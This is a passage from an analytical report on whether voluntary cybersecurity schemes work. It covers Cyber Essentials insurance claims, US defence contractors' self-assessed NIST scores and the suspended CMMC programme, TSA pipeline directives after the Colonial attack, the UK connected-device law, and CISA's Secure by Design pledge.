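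Feryal Clark, then the cybersecurity minister, used the new figure in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (2024), saying that certificate holders were "92% less likely" to make a claim. Clark said the government had always believed that the scheme improved security and added, "we can now prove that it does".

The published statements do not support such a strong conclusion. None includes the number of policies or claims, or a reason for the rise from 80% to 92%. The number of claims matters because, when there are not many, a few more or fewer can change the percentage a lot. If uncertified customers made 100 claims, an equal number of certified customers would make 20 claims at an 80% reduction and 8 at a 92% reduction, a difference of only 12.

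None of the statements mentions a correction for differences between the two groups either. Both groups have the same cover, but they may differ in size, industry and how careful they were before one of them sought certificates. If the comparison uses the policy bundled with the certificate, holders received it at no extra charge, while other customers may have bought it because they expected trouble. Some certificate holders told Pye Tait that they already had larger policies elsewhere, so they might have claimed on those instead.

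Selection may not explain the whole gap. In the earlier invented example, careless firms claimed four times as often as careful ones. Even if every certificate holder were careful and every other customer careless, holders would claim 75% less often, not 92%. Real firms may differ by more than that, but a gap this large makes it plausible that certification itself has some benefit. We cannot tell from the published data how large that benefit is.

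Suppose, though, that the certificate really does prevent 92% of claims among its holders. If 1% of firms hold it, and all firms would otherwise face the same risk, the effect on the national total is:

share of firms certified × reduction among them = 0.01 × 0.92 = 0.0092, or about 0.9%.

If a country had 100,000 firms and 1% of them would claim each year without the scheme, there would be 1,000 claims. If 1,000 of those firms were certified and their claims fell from 10 to an average of 0.8, the national total would fall to 990.8.

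At 3.3% coverage, the current share among businesses with employees, the reduction would rise to about 3%. It would be larger if certified firms would otherwise have made more than their share of claims, and smaller if they were already safer than average. The total cost of attacks could also fall by a larger percentage than the number of claims, because large firms are more likely to be certified and can suffer larger losses. But the scheme cannot reduce the national claim rate much while so few small firms are certified, however well it works for those that are.

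### When a buyer requires the certificate

Customers' requirements have led many organisations to join the scheme. In Pye Tait's survey, 35% of current and former holders gave a contractual requirement as their main reason for first joining, and another 17% said a customer had required it. Only 16% named better security. The evaluation's summary attributes the 35% to government contracts, but the survey answer did not specify whose contract.

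Private buyers now prompt about as many certifications as the government does. In the year to June 2026, applicants cited a commercial contract as the reason for about 5,700 certificates and a government contract for about 5,300. Together with requirements from insurers, regulators and grant providers, these contracts accounted for 29% of all certificates. CyberSmart warns that customers' influence is probably greater than this, since the most common reason applicants gave, at 40%, was to give customers confidence.

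Organisations that check their suppliers' security estimated that the checks took an average of 58 minutes less for a supplier with the basic certificate and 84 minutes less for one with Plus. However, some certified suppliers said that customers still sent them the same long questionnaires. Only 15% of current and former certificate holders required the certificate from their own suppliers and planned to continue, while 51% neither required it nor were considering doing so.

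One very small business told Pye Tait that "the government approach of asking nicely is not working". Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, similarly told The Record that the government had offered incentives without penalties. But he doubted whether making the certificate compulsory for every organisation would justify the cost of enforcement.

Requiring a certificate can also help researchers avoid a selection effect, because suppliers that would never have volunteered have to join.

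The best-known example is St James's Place, a wealth management company that requires Plus throughout its network of partner firms. IASME quotes the company as reporting an "around 80% reduction in cyber security incidents", which it links to the controls. This figure is more informative than the insurance comparison in one respect, because the partners did not choose whether to join. But IASME's announcement does not give the number of incidents, the period covered or the definition of an incident, and it does not compare the partners with similar firms over the same years. The company may have introduced other protections at the same time, or imposed the requirement after an unusually bad year.

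In his speech, Clark extended the claim to buyers in general, saying that organisations that require the certificate from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The evaluation published that day offers little support for this. Of 315 organisations that answered a question about using the scheme to manage supplier risks, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

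More buyers have since begun to ask for the certificate. Several of Britain's largest banks agreed in 2024 to explore using it more in their checks on suppliers. In *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), the Ministry of Defence asks all its industry partners to reach the lowest level of its own scheme by 31 December 2026. That level requires Cyber Essentials for the business-critical systems it covers.

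## Self-assessed security among American defence contractors

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also contractually requires suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to meet security requirements. Although this is not a voluntary framework, the case matters because for years the department accepted suppliers' own statements that they complied, and nobody routinely checked them. When inspectors eventually did, they could compare what firms had promised with what they had done.

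The requirement covers "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but must be protected under law or government policy, such as technical data about weapons. About 200,000 companies supply the department, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), and roughly three-quarters of them are small businesses. Many never handle such information.

### The 110 requirements and the score

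Since 2016, the department has required contractors that hold this information to meet the 110 security requirements in a NIST document called SP 800-171. Unlike NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the document sets requirements that a firm can fail to meet. A contractor must, for example, use two-step login, limit each employee's access to what the job requires, and track security incidents.

The contractor writes a system security plan describing how it meets each requirement. Where it falls short, it can write a plan of action instead, and NIST set no deadline for completing that plan. The Department of Defense acknowledged in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) that it had relied on bidders' own statements and verified them only "in some instances".

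From 30 November 2020, contractors also had to file a score before they could win a new contract. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) set out three levels of assessment. Contractors score themselves in a Basic assessment, and government assessors carry out the Medium and High ones. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) rates confidence in a Basic score as "Low" because the contractor generated it.

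The score starts at 110 and falls by 5, 3 or 1 points for each unmet requirement, depending on its weight. Suppose a firm has not met four of the 5-point requirements, six of the 3-point ones and ten of the 1-point ones:

110 − (4 × 5) − (6 × 3) − (10 × 1) = 110 − 20 − 18 − 10 = 62

This firm meets 90 of the 110 requirements. A firm that met none would score −203, according to *What is DFARS 7019*, a guide from PreVeil, which sells compliance products. The top score is 110, so the scale covers 313 points.

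The firm could honestly file its 62 and still win work, as long as it had a plan for the remaining requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also required contractors to give the date when they expected to reach 110. But a firm might still worry that a low score would put off a customer, and it had little reason to expect an inspection.

### What the Inspector General found

In June 2018, the Secretary of Defense asked the department's Inspector General to find out whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information. The resulting *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. The auditors dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the firm held none of this information, or it kept the information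 on government systems. They assessed the remaining nine, plus one firm from an earlier audit.

At one of the ten, the auditors discuss only a security incident, so the figures below come in practice from nine firms.

| Weakness | Contractors |
|---|---|
| Inadequate locking of accounts after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
| Two-step login not enforced | 7 |
| Strong passwords not enforced | 7 |
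| Known flaws not fixed in time | 6 |
| Information on USB drives and discs not protected | 6 |
| System activity not recorded or reviewed | 3 |
| Employees given more access than their duties required | 3 |

The count of firms with gaps in two-step login may be too low, since the detailed findings describe gaps at all nine. The count for account locking is less serious than it looks, because NIST SP 800-171 requires accounts to lock but sets no time limit, and the auditors preferred a stricter standard that did not bind contractors. The department's technology office rejected the auditors' recommendation to impose fixed limits, arguing that federal rules did not allow them.

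Some contractors had decided that a requirement was not worth the trouble. One let computers sit unlocked for an hour because employees had complained about typing their passwords too often. Its system administrator said two-step login was a financial hardship for small businesses. Another firm thought its locked building made two-step login unnecessary. A third firm's own rules required it to fix serious flaws within 48 hours, but it left five open from August to December 2018.

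Inspection changed some firms' behaviour. One contractor switched on two-step login during the audit. But the firm from the earlier audit still let employees copy sensitive files to unprotected drives eight months after that audit's report criticised the practice.

The auditors did not choose their sample at random, so nobody can project these failure rates onto all 12,075 contractors. Even so, they found weaknesses at every firm whose controls they examined, and all of those firms had signed contracts requiring the controls. The nine selected firms held 3,374 contracts between them, so the sample included major suppliers.

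The department had been unable to notice because its contracting offices had no process for verifying security before or after they awarded a contract, and they did not always know which contractors held the information.

### How far self-reported scores exceed assessed ones

In 2019, the department's new Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) began inspecting contractors itself. It started with on-site visits to some of the department's "largest contractors", according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*.

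By October 2024, the centre had assessed 357 organisations, equal to about 4% of the 8,350 medium and large organisations that the Department of Defense estimated would eventually need an outside assessment. It gave priority to those that supported critical programmes, faced particular threats or had attracted senior officials' attention, so its results do not represent contractors in general. It also usually scheduled assessments three to six months ahead, which gave firms time to prepare.

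The centre later planned document checks that could have shown how accurate self-reported scores were. SSE, a consulting firm, quoted Nick DelRosso, one of the centre's officials, as saying that it would examine companies with a range of self-reported scores. The department does not appear to have published an overall comparison of self-reported and assessed scores.

Jacob Hill, a director at Summit 7, said in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* that contractors report high scores and that DIBCAC then finds they are "probably 100, 150 points less". An error of that size would turn a perfect 110 into a score between 10 and −40. But Hill gave no sample or average, and Summit 7 earns money by helping contractors comply.

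MeriTalk reported a survey of contractors with more favourable results. Among those that had undergone an outside assessment, 63% said they had passed at the first attempt, and 97% had hired outside help to prepare. The pass rate is weak evidence about contractors in general, because firms that pay for an assessment are likely to be the ones that expect to pass.

These sources support the conclusion that self-reported scores can be badly wrong, but they are not enough to estimate how wrong the scores usually are. They also suggest that some weaknesses persist. In May 2026, DelRosso named two-step login as one of the two requirements that contractors struggle with most, according to Federal News Network's *DIBCAC's Nick DelRosso on evolving role of CMMC assessments* (2026). It had also been among the most common failures in the audit seven years earlier.

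### The penalty for a false score

A contractor that knowingly files a false score risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from firms that deceive it to get paid. The Justice Department has a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative for such cases.

The defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to a $4.6 million settlement in March 2025. According to SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment*, a software vendor's guide, MORSECORP had reported a score of 104, but an outside assessment in July 2022 gave it −142. That was 246 points lower, on a scale that spans 313 points.

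A score of 104 means a firm has lost six points, so it can have at most six unmet requirements. MORSECORP was failing 78% of the requirements, or about 86. This is the clearest documented gap between what a contractor claimed and what it did, but it is probably an extreme one, because the government pursues the cases it suspects are the worst.

The threat of a lawsuit deters firms only if they think they might get caught. Suppose a firm can save $150,000 by ignoring the requirements, and a false score would cost it $4.6 million if the government found out. If the firm cares only about money, lying is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below about 3% ($150,000 ÷ $4.6 million). Settlements vary, and executives also fear for their reputations. But the threat may have had little effect on a firm that expected no inspection and no whistle-blower.

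The law also does not cover every wrong score. A small manufacturer that misunderstands a requirement and gives itself full marks has not made a false claim in the legal sense, but an assessor could catch the mistake.

### Replacing self-assessment with certification

In 2019, the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), saying it wanted to move away from self-attestation. The programme's main purpose was to verify that contractors met existing security requirements, and it added few new ones for most of them.

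Contractors objected to the cost and complexity of the first version. The department received about 750 public comments, began a review in March 2021 and announced a simpler version that November. The final programme has three levels.

| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who assesses the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
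| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical information of this kind | 134 | DIBCAC, every three years, after an outside assessor has certified the firm at Level 2 |

At Level 2, contractors can assess themselves only if the information they handle is not defence-related. Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply.

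A firm can pass Level 2 conditionally if it scores at least 88 points, which is 80% of the maximum, and the rules allow it to postpone the requirements it missed. It then has 180 days to meet them, and a second assessment must confirm that it has. The firm that scored 62 in the earlier example would fail. Under the old system, it could have kept its plan of action open indefinitely.

The department planned to phase in the programme over three years. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), Phase 2 would have introduced outside assessments at Level 2 a year later, and Phase 3 would have added the government's Level 3 assessments in November 2027. In Phase 4, starting in November 2028, the requirements would have applied to all relevant contracts.

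### Too few assessors

The plan depended on private companies to do the checking. By December 2025, the programme's accreditation body, The Cyber AB, had authorised 92 assessment organisations, and 633 people had qualified as certified assessors. Another 28 organisations were at earlier stages of approval.

The department expected these organisations to complete 135 assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. Divided among 92 organisations, that is about seven each in the second year and 48 in the fourth, or nearly one a week. The early targets look achievable, but meeting the later ones would have required a much larger workforce.

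Specialists interviewed by Host (2026) for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* thought the shortage of assessors was already serious. They said the Pentagon needed thousands, rather than about 100, to cut waiting times and fees. The figure of 100 seems to count assessment organisations, since several hundred individual assessors had qualified by then.

GAO found that the department had not planned for a shortage of assessors. Officials regarded their number as outside the department's control and said they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. The department accepted its recommendation to plan for such problems.

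### Who pays for the checking

Small firms complained most about the cost, and the estimates vary widely because they cover different things. The department estimated that an assessment alone would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. Michael Duffey, the department's head of acquisition, put the average cost of complying with Level 2 at about $150,000. According to a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms' interests, estimated that costs could reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needed an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that could assess itself.

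By the agency's figures, a firm that assessed itself would still face about two-thirds of the higher cost. Much of the burden therefore seems to come from meeting and documenting the requirements, which contracts had imposed since 2016. A firm that first faced this cost under CMMC may not have been doing what it had already promised. Some of this money may still be wasted, because a firm can spend heavily on records that satisfy an assessor but don't make its systems safer.

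Callye Keen, chief executive of the manufacturer Kform, told GovCIO Media that each year the company had to choose between compliance and another machine, robot or engineer. Contractors also complained that officials label sensitive information inconsistently. Several industry groups said this leads large contractors to impose the requirements on suppliers that never see that information, according to Secureframe (2026), a compliance software company. Cummings (2026) reports in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that universities that do military research asked for more flexible requirements.

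A department official had earlier replied that contractors could build the cost into their rates and "pass it on to the government" (Federal News Network, *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative*, 2025). This works better for a large contractor with steady orders than for a small one, which has to pay before it knows whether it will win the contract.

### The suspension in 2026

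The department then came to agree with the contractors. On 13 July 2026, four months before Phase 2 was due, it suspended the outside assessments and ordered a 60-day review of the whole programme. Officials described CMMC as "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly, according to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026).

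Duffey told contracting officers to remove the requirements for outside and government certification from new solicitations and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Self-assessments stayed compulsory, and the department said it would continue some government inspections. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) advised contractors that the 110 security requirements and the risk of a False Claims Act suit had not changed.

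Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, called the programme a "check-the-box point-in-time view" of how a company handles information. The criticism is partly fair, since a firm could pass in March and stop installing updates in April. But a self-assessment also covers only one point in time, and no one outside the firm checks it.

Some of the strongest defenders of outside assessment have a stake in it. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation that had itself been inspected by government assessors, had earlier called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity".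 The Inspector General's findings support their claim that self-assessment failed, but do not show that certification would have reduced breaches. The department suspended Phase 2 before anyone could measure its effect.

Before the suspension, contractors had been "hustling" to get outside assessments ahead of the November deadline, DefenseScoop reported. The suspension removed that pressure and reduced the benefit to firms that had already paid for assessments.

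Leslie Beavers, formerly the department's second-ranking technology official, told GovCIO Media that firms could assess themselves and remain legally liable for their answers, while the government scanned their internet-facing systems. Beavers thought this cheaper compromise could provide "80% or 90%" of the assurance needed. But scans would miss many of the weaknesses found in the 2019 audit, such as employees copying sensitive files to unprotected USB drives.

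The review had received more than 1,100 responses by early September, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Most respondents were businesses that would have had to pay for the assessments, so the result measures the programme's unpopularity more than its value. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in late October the review's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-running problems.

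## Pipelines and connected devices: two voluntary codes replaced by law

Pipelines and connected devices allow a comparison of how firms behave before and after a practice becomes compulsory. Defence contractors don't, because they had a contractual duty to protect information from the start. Security guidelines for American pipeline operators were voluntary until a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 and the government then issued binding orders. In Britain, makers of internet-connected household products had a voluntary code from 2018, and part of it became law in April 2024.

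### Voluntary guidelines for pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens American airline passengers, has also overseen pipeline security since 2001. Congress gave the TSA the power to issue regulations, but the agency relied on voluntary guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security*. The industry maintained that regulations were unnecessary because operators already had effective security programmes.

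Jack Fox, who ran TSA's pipeline programme from 2002 to 2016, thought persuasion worked faster than regulation. He said in Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021) that a single call from the agency could get a company to change its practice by the next day. Pipeline companies also had a reason to cooperate. Tim Conway, a former director at an electric utility, recalled that the pipeline industry wanted to avoid compulsory cybersecurity standards like those large electricity companies had faced since 2008.

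TSA issued its guidelines in 2011 and revised them in March 2018 to include most of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Each operator decided which of its facilities were critical and which measures applied to them. TSA offered to review operators' security policies and inspect their critical facilities, but an operator could decline the offer or ignore the resulting advice.

GAO examined the programme in 2018, and its findings suggest that a shortage of staff was a bigger problem than refusals. TSA officials said no operator had ever declined a review, but the pipeline branch had 14 staff in 2013, one in 2014 and six from 2015 to 2018. It needed to review 46 companies to cover the 100 most critical pipeline systems. It completed no company reviews in fiscal year 2014, and by July of fiscal year 2018 it had completed 23. Six of the ten operators GAO interviewed said TSA's limited expertise might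 weaken the cybersecurity part of its reviews.

The guidelines also let companies avoid inspection. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 most critical systems had told TSA that they had no critical facilities, so TSA had none to inspect on those systems. TSA officials said these systems had enough spare capacity to manage without any one of their sites. But three of the ten operators told GAO that some companies might be taking advantage of the vague criteria.

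All ten said they had adopted the parts of the 2011 guidelines they considered applicable. TSA could not judge how much difference this made across the industry, because for five years it had not tracked whether companies acted on the recommendations from its reviews.

In December 2018, TSA and CISA began offering a more thorough network review, the one that Colonial put off. Specialists examine how a company's computer systems connect and analyse some of the traffic between them.

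### Colonial Pipeline before the attack

Colonial supplies nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. On 7 May 2021, after ransomware locked some of its business computers, the company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week, causing fuel shortages. It paid a $4.4 million ransom. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told Congress that the attackers had used a stolen password on an old remote-access connection without two-step login. The company's IT staff had not known the connection existed, according to PubKGroup's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends shutdown and ransom payment in congressional hearing*.

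Accounts of Colonial's earlier dealings with TSA differ. Bonnie Watson Coleman, who chaired a House subcommittee on transport security, said TSA reported asking the company at least 13 times to take part in assessments. She said in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (2021), the record of a June 2021 hearing, that Colonial had sometimes not answered. Company and industry officials described three discussions over the previous year about scheduling a network review. Both figures could be right, because the 13 requests also covered physical security.

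Blount denied that Colonial had refused the review, saying it had postponed it because of Covid-19 restrictions and a move to a new building. According to CyberScoop, Watson Coleman replied, "Delaying these assessments for so long amounts to declining them." Sonya Proctor, the TSA official responsible for pipelines, testified that Colonial had taken part in company and facility reviews in the past and that talks about the network review had been continuing.

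Colonial had made some effort on security. It told E&E News that it took part in yearly TSA interviews, which had included questions about cybersecurity (*Colonial touts cyber 'best practices.' It was still hacked*). It also said it had hired four outside firms to assess its security over four years and had raised its IT spending by about 50% since 2017.

Colonial had therefore accepted TSA's interviews while postponing the more demanding network review. John Cusimano, a security consultant, told Stars and Stripes that the interviews were "pretty easy" to get through. The network review might not have exposed the forgotten connection, but specialists inspecting the network would have had a better chance of finding it than officials questioning staff who did not know it existed.

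### The 2021 directives and the 2022 rewrite

TSA issued its first binding cybersecurity directive for pipelines within three weeks of the attack, and a second in July 2021. Together they made several voluntary practices compulsory for the operators TSA considered most critical.

| Practice | Before the attack | Under the 2021 directives |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting cyberattacks | TSA asked operators to report them | Operators must report them to CISA |
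| Comparing security with the guidelines | Operators chose whether to do so | Operators must do so, identify any gaps and send TSA the results |
| Network design review | By invitation, from December 2018 | Every year |
| Protective measures | Operators chose from the guidelines | Operators must carry out the measures in the directive |

Industry representatives objected that the rules were too prescriptive. A fixed deadline for installing software updates, for example, might suit an office laptop but not a computer controlling a pump that has to keep running. Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association later told Congress that "check-the-box" compliance was not the same as security and that companies could reach the same result in different ways (Denbow 2024). The Record reported that two TSA officials at the same hearing acknowledged mistakes in the first directives and said the agency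 had corrected them by working more closely with industry.

TSA rewrote the second directive in July 2022. It now sets the results that operators must achieve and lets them choose how, according to CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners*. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) says that each operator must identify its critical computer systems, separate its networks, control who has access and monitor continuously for intruders. Each operator must also write a plan for doing this and get TSA's approval for it.

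This approach has some of the flexibility of NIST's framework, but an operator cannot leave out a required goal, and TSA can reject a weak plan.

### Compliance and the unfinished rule

TSA does not appear to have published the share of operators that comply, and it did not ensure that all of them met the 2021 requirements on time. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General recommended that TSA set up a formal system to track compliance and follow up on whether operators had fixed their weaknesses, HSToday reported. GAO had criticised TSA for poor follow-up five years earlier, when the programme was voluntary, and the problem persisted after the measures became compulsory.

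The current system includes more regular checks. Each of the roughly 100 companies it covers must have at least a third of the measures in its plan audited every year, according to PolicyRisk's *TSA Renews Pipeline Security Paperwork, the Least Thrilling Pipeline Update*, a summary of a federal notice.

The directives are temporary, and TSA has kept them in force by renewing them. In 2023 it was aiming to publish a permanent rule by September 2024, but in November 2024 it published only a proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*. The proposed rule covers pipelines and railways and would require some bus companies to report attacks. In June 2026, five years after the attack on Colonial, the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) still described the rule as proposed. It also noted concern that this rule and two others from the same department would place overlapping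 demands on companies.

### The British code for connected devices

In October 2018, the British government published its code of practice for makers of products such as smart speakers, cameras and fitness trackers. The code had 13 guidelines and no penalties. It asked manufacturers to stop using the same default password on every device, give people a way to report security flaws and keep software up to date.

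The government began consulting on compulsory rules in 2019, and Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers selling to British consumers have had to avoid common default passwords and state how long they will provide security updates. They must also publish a way to report flaws and say when people who report them can expect a response. Retailers must check that the products they stock comply.

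The reporting requirement matters because outside researchers find many of the flaws in these products. A researcher normally tells the manufacturer privately, gives it time (often 30 to 90 days) to release a fix, and then publishes the details. A researcher who cannot reach the manufacturer may have to choose between keeping quiet and publishing a flaw that criminals could use.

It is also easy to check from outside, because a manufacturer either publishes a contact route or does not. Copper Horse, a British security company, has checked every year since 2018 in surveys for the Internet of Things Security Foundation, an industry body. The latest, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), covers 491 manufacturers found through the best-seller lists of popular retailers around the world. In 2025, 199 of them had a way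 to report a flaw on their websites.

| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | Change in percentage points | British rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | – | Voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | +3.6 | Voluntary code |
| 2020 | 18.9% | +5.6 | Voluntary code |
| 2021 | 21.6% | +2.7 | Voluntary code |
| 2022 | 27.1% | +5.5 | Voluntary code |
| 2023 | 24.0% | −3.1 | Voluntary code |
| 2024 | 35.6% | +11.6 | Law from April |
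| 2025 | 40.5% | +4.9 | Law |

The fall in 2023 came when the researchers greatly enlarged their sample, so it doesn't mean manufacturers were withdrawing their policies. The percentage also depends on which manufacturers are surveyed. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* surveyed 75 makers of popular devices and found that only 28% lacked an easily found contact for reporting flaws. The trend in the yearly surveys is therefore more informative than the percentage in any one year.

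### How much the device law changed

Under the voluntary code, the share of manufacturers with a way to report flaws rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022. From 2023 to 2025 it rose by 8.3 points a year, although most of that rise came in 2024. Measuring from 2022 instead gives 4.5 points a year, which would suggest that the law made almost no difference, but 2023 is the fairer starting point because the researchers had enlarged the sample by then.

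In 2022 the researchers extended the existing trend and predicted a share of just under 40% in 2025, very close to the actual 40.5%. Adoption might therefore have continued at the same pace without the law. But the sample now includes more manufacturers with weak practices, so the forecast should have been harder to reach. The earlier trend may also have included companies preparing for the law, since the government had started consulting on it in 2019.

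The law's effect is easier to detect in its more specific requirement, a published timetable for responding to reports. A manufacturer that had only become more aware of security might add a contact address but would have less reason to add a timetable. The share of manufacturers with both more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and Panesar and colleagues think the law may explain the jump. The share rose to 27.7% in 2025.

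Changes at individual companies also suggest that the law had an effect. Of the manufacturers surveyed in both 2024 and 2025, 24 gained a way for people to report flaws and five lost one. Twenty of the 24 went from nothing to both a reporting route and a timetable. Some new policies mentioned the British law by name, and others appeared in the legal compliance section of the company's website.

Comparing countries is less helpful. Panesar and colleagues also checked the manufacturers of popular devices at selected retailers.

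| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Other European countries | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| United States | 45.3% | 77.8% |

British retailers had the highest share in both years, as we would expect if the law worked, but their share rose the least in the second year. The American increase is partly due to a change in method. The researchers limited each retailer to 15 manufacturers in 2025, which cut Walmart's list from 29 manufacturers and left only its best-selling brands. Among the four British retailers with 15 manufacturers in both years, the share rose from 73% to 90%.

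American retailers are a poor comparison group because manufacturers often sell the same product in several countries. A company that publishes a reporting address to comply with British law makes it available to American customers too. Some manufacturers may also have been preparing for the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which takes full effect in 2027.

Disclosure policies can also become common without a law like the British one. Panesar and colleagues found that 44 of 48 manufacturers of connected devices for businesses had one, although the British government was still asking for views on security rules for such products in 2025. One possible reason is that business customers, unlike households buying light bulbs, ask about security before they buy.

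The evidence suggests that the device law had a moderate effect. It probably caused much of the increase in published timetables and some of the increase in reporting routes, but many manufacturers would have added a reporting route anyway. The surveys cannot show how much of the earlier growth came from the code, because they began in the year it appeared and there is no prior trend for comparison.

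### Whether the attack or the law changed pipeline security

The effects of the attack and the directives are harder to separate in the pipeline case. Colonial agreed to a network review about three weeks after the attack, before the July directive made such reviews compulsory. But by then the government had announced that binding standards were coming, so Colonial could have been responding to the attack, political pressure or the expected rules.

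Growing awareness of the threat explains the change in policy less well. Chinese hackers targeted American gas pipeline networks in 2012, and an industry official told Stars and Stripes that the campaign made companies think, "Oh, we are a target." Two years later, TSA's pipeline branch had one employee, and the guidelines stayed voluntary for another seven years. Companies may have improved their defences during that time, but TSA was not collecting the information that would show whether they had.

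More staff also made a difference, without any change in the law. TSA expanded its pipeline team from six positions to 34 after October 2019, and by late May 2021 it had carried out 23 voluntary network reviews that year. With enough staff, a voluntary programme could evidently reach many willing companies. The directives added the power to set deadlines for companies that kept postponing.

### What the laws did not fix

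In 2025, more than a year after the law took effect, 11 of the 81 entries on the researchers' lists for British retailers were for manufacturers with no way to report a security flaw. Six were on the list for Amazon's British site, four on Tesco's and one on Smyths Toys'. The lists for Currys, John Lewis and Argos had none.

The problem is worse among less established manufacturers. Only 16 of the 68 that the researchers added to the worldwide survey in 2025 had a disclosure policy. They also found an unbranded vehicle tracker on Walmart's American website, and a regulator would struggle to enforce any law against a manufacturer it cannot identify.

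Progress also varies by product. The IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024) identified health and fitness products, lighting and home security as weak areas. A year later, only 20% of health and fitness manufacturers and 33% of security device makers gave people a way to report flaws, compared with 81% of companies making Wi-Fi and networking equipment. At the pace recorded in 2025, Panesar and colleagues estimate that every manufacturer would offer one by about 2040, though they expect the European law to speed this up.

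A published policy may also be of little use. Tefal printed the address of its disclosure policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Six manufacturers had policies that ruled out public disclosure of flaws. The survey does not measure whether companies fix the flaws researchers report, so a manufacturer could pass both parts of the test and still leave its products insecure.

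The pipeline directives also leave gaps. They apply to about 100 companies in an industry with more than 3,000 operators, although the largest systems carry most of the energy. GAO told Congress in November 2024 that the directives did not follow leading practices for dealing with ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them. TSA has not published figures showing whether attacks on pipelines have become less frequent or less damaging since 2021.

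## Public pledges by software makers and network operators

Outsiders could easily see which device makers had published a disclosure policy, but many other security promises are harder to check. In 2024, CISA persuaded dozens of software makers to sign a public pledge, but outsiders could measure little of what the signers did to keep it. In 2014, a group of network operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary scheme. Outsiders can judge its members from public records of internet traffic routes.

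### Seven goals and one year

CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 for makers of business software, including cloud services. Signers promised a "good-faith effort" to work towards seven goals over the following year.

| Goal | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Get more customers to use two-step login | The login rules, but not how many customers use it |
| Reduce default passwords | One product at a time |
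| Reduce at least one whole class of software flaw | Very little, without the company's own records |
| Get more customers to install security updates | Old versions on machines that face the internet |
| Publish a policy for reporting flaws | The policy itself |
| Publish prompt, properly labelled records of serious flaws | The records, but not flaws the company kept quiet about |
| Help customers find evidence of break-ins | The product's documentation |

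CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* let each signer decide how to meet the goals and how to demonstrate progress. A company could start with a few products and choose which class of flaw to reduce. To show progress on two-step login, it could publish either the share of customers using that feature or a blog post about what it had changed. CISA encouraged companies that made no measurable progress to tell the agency why, but did not require it.

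CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that signers keep it. The agency originally wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives resisted, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The resulting pledge requires less than self-attestation, because signers promise only to try.

### Many signers, few reports

The pledge had 68 signers at launch and 248 six months later. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, put the number at more than 250 in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*. The number reached 367 by June 2026, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the security company Bright Defense.

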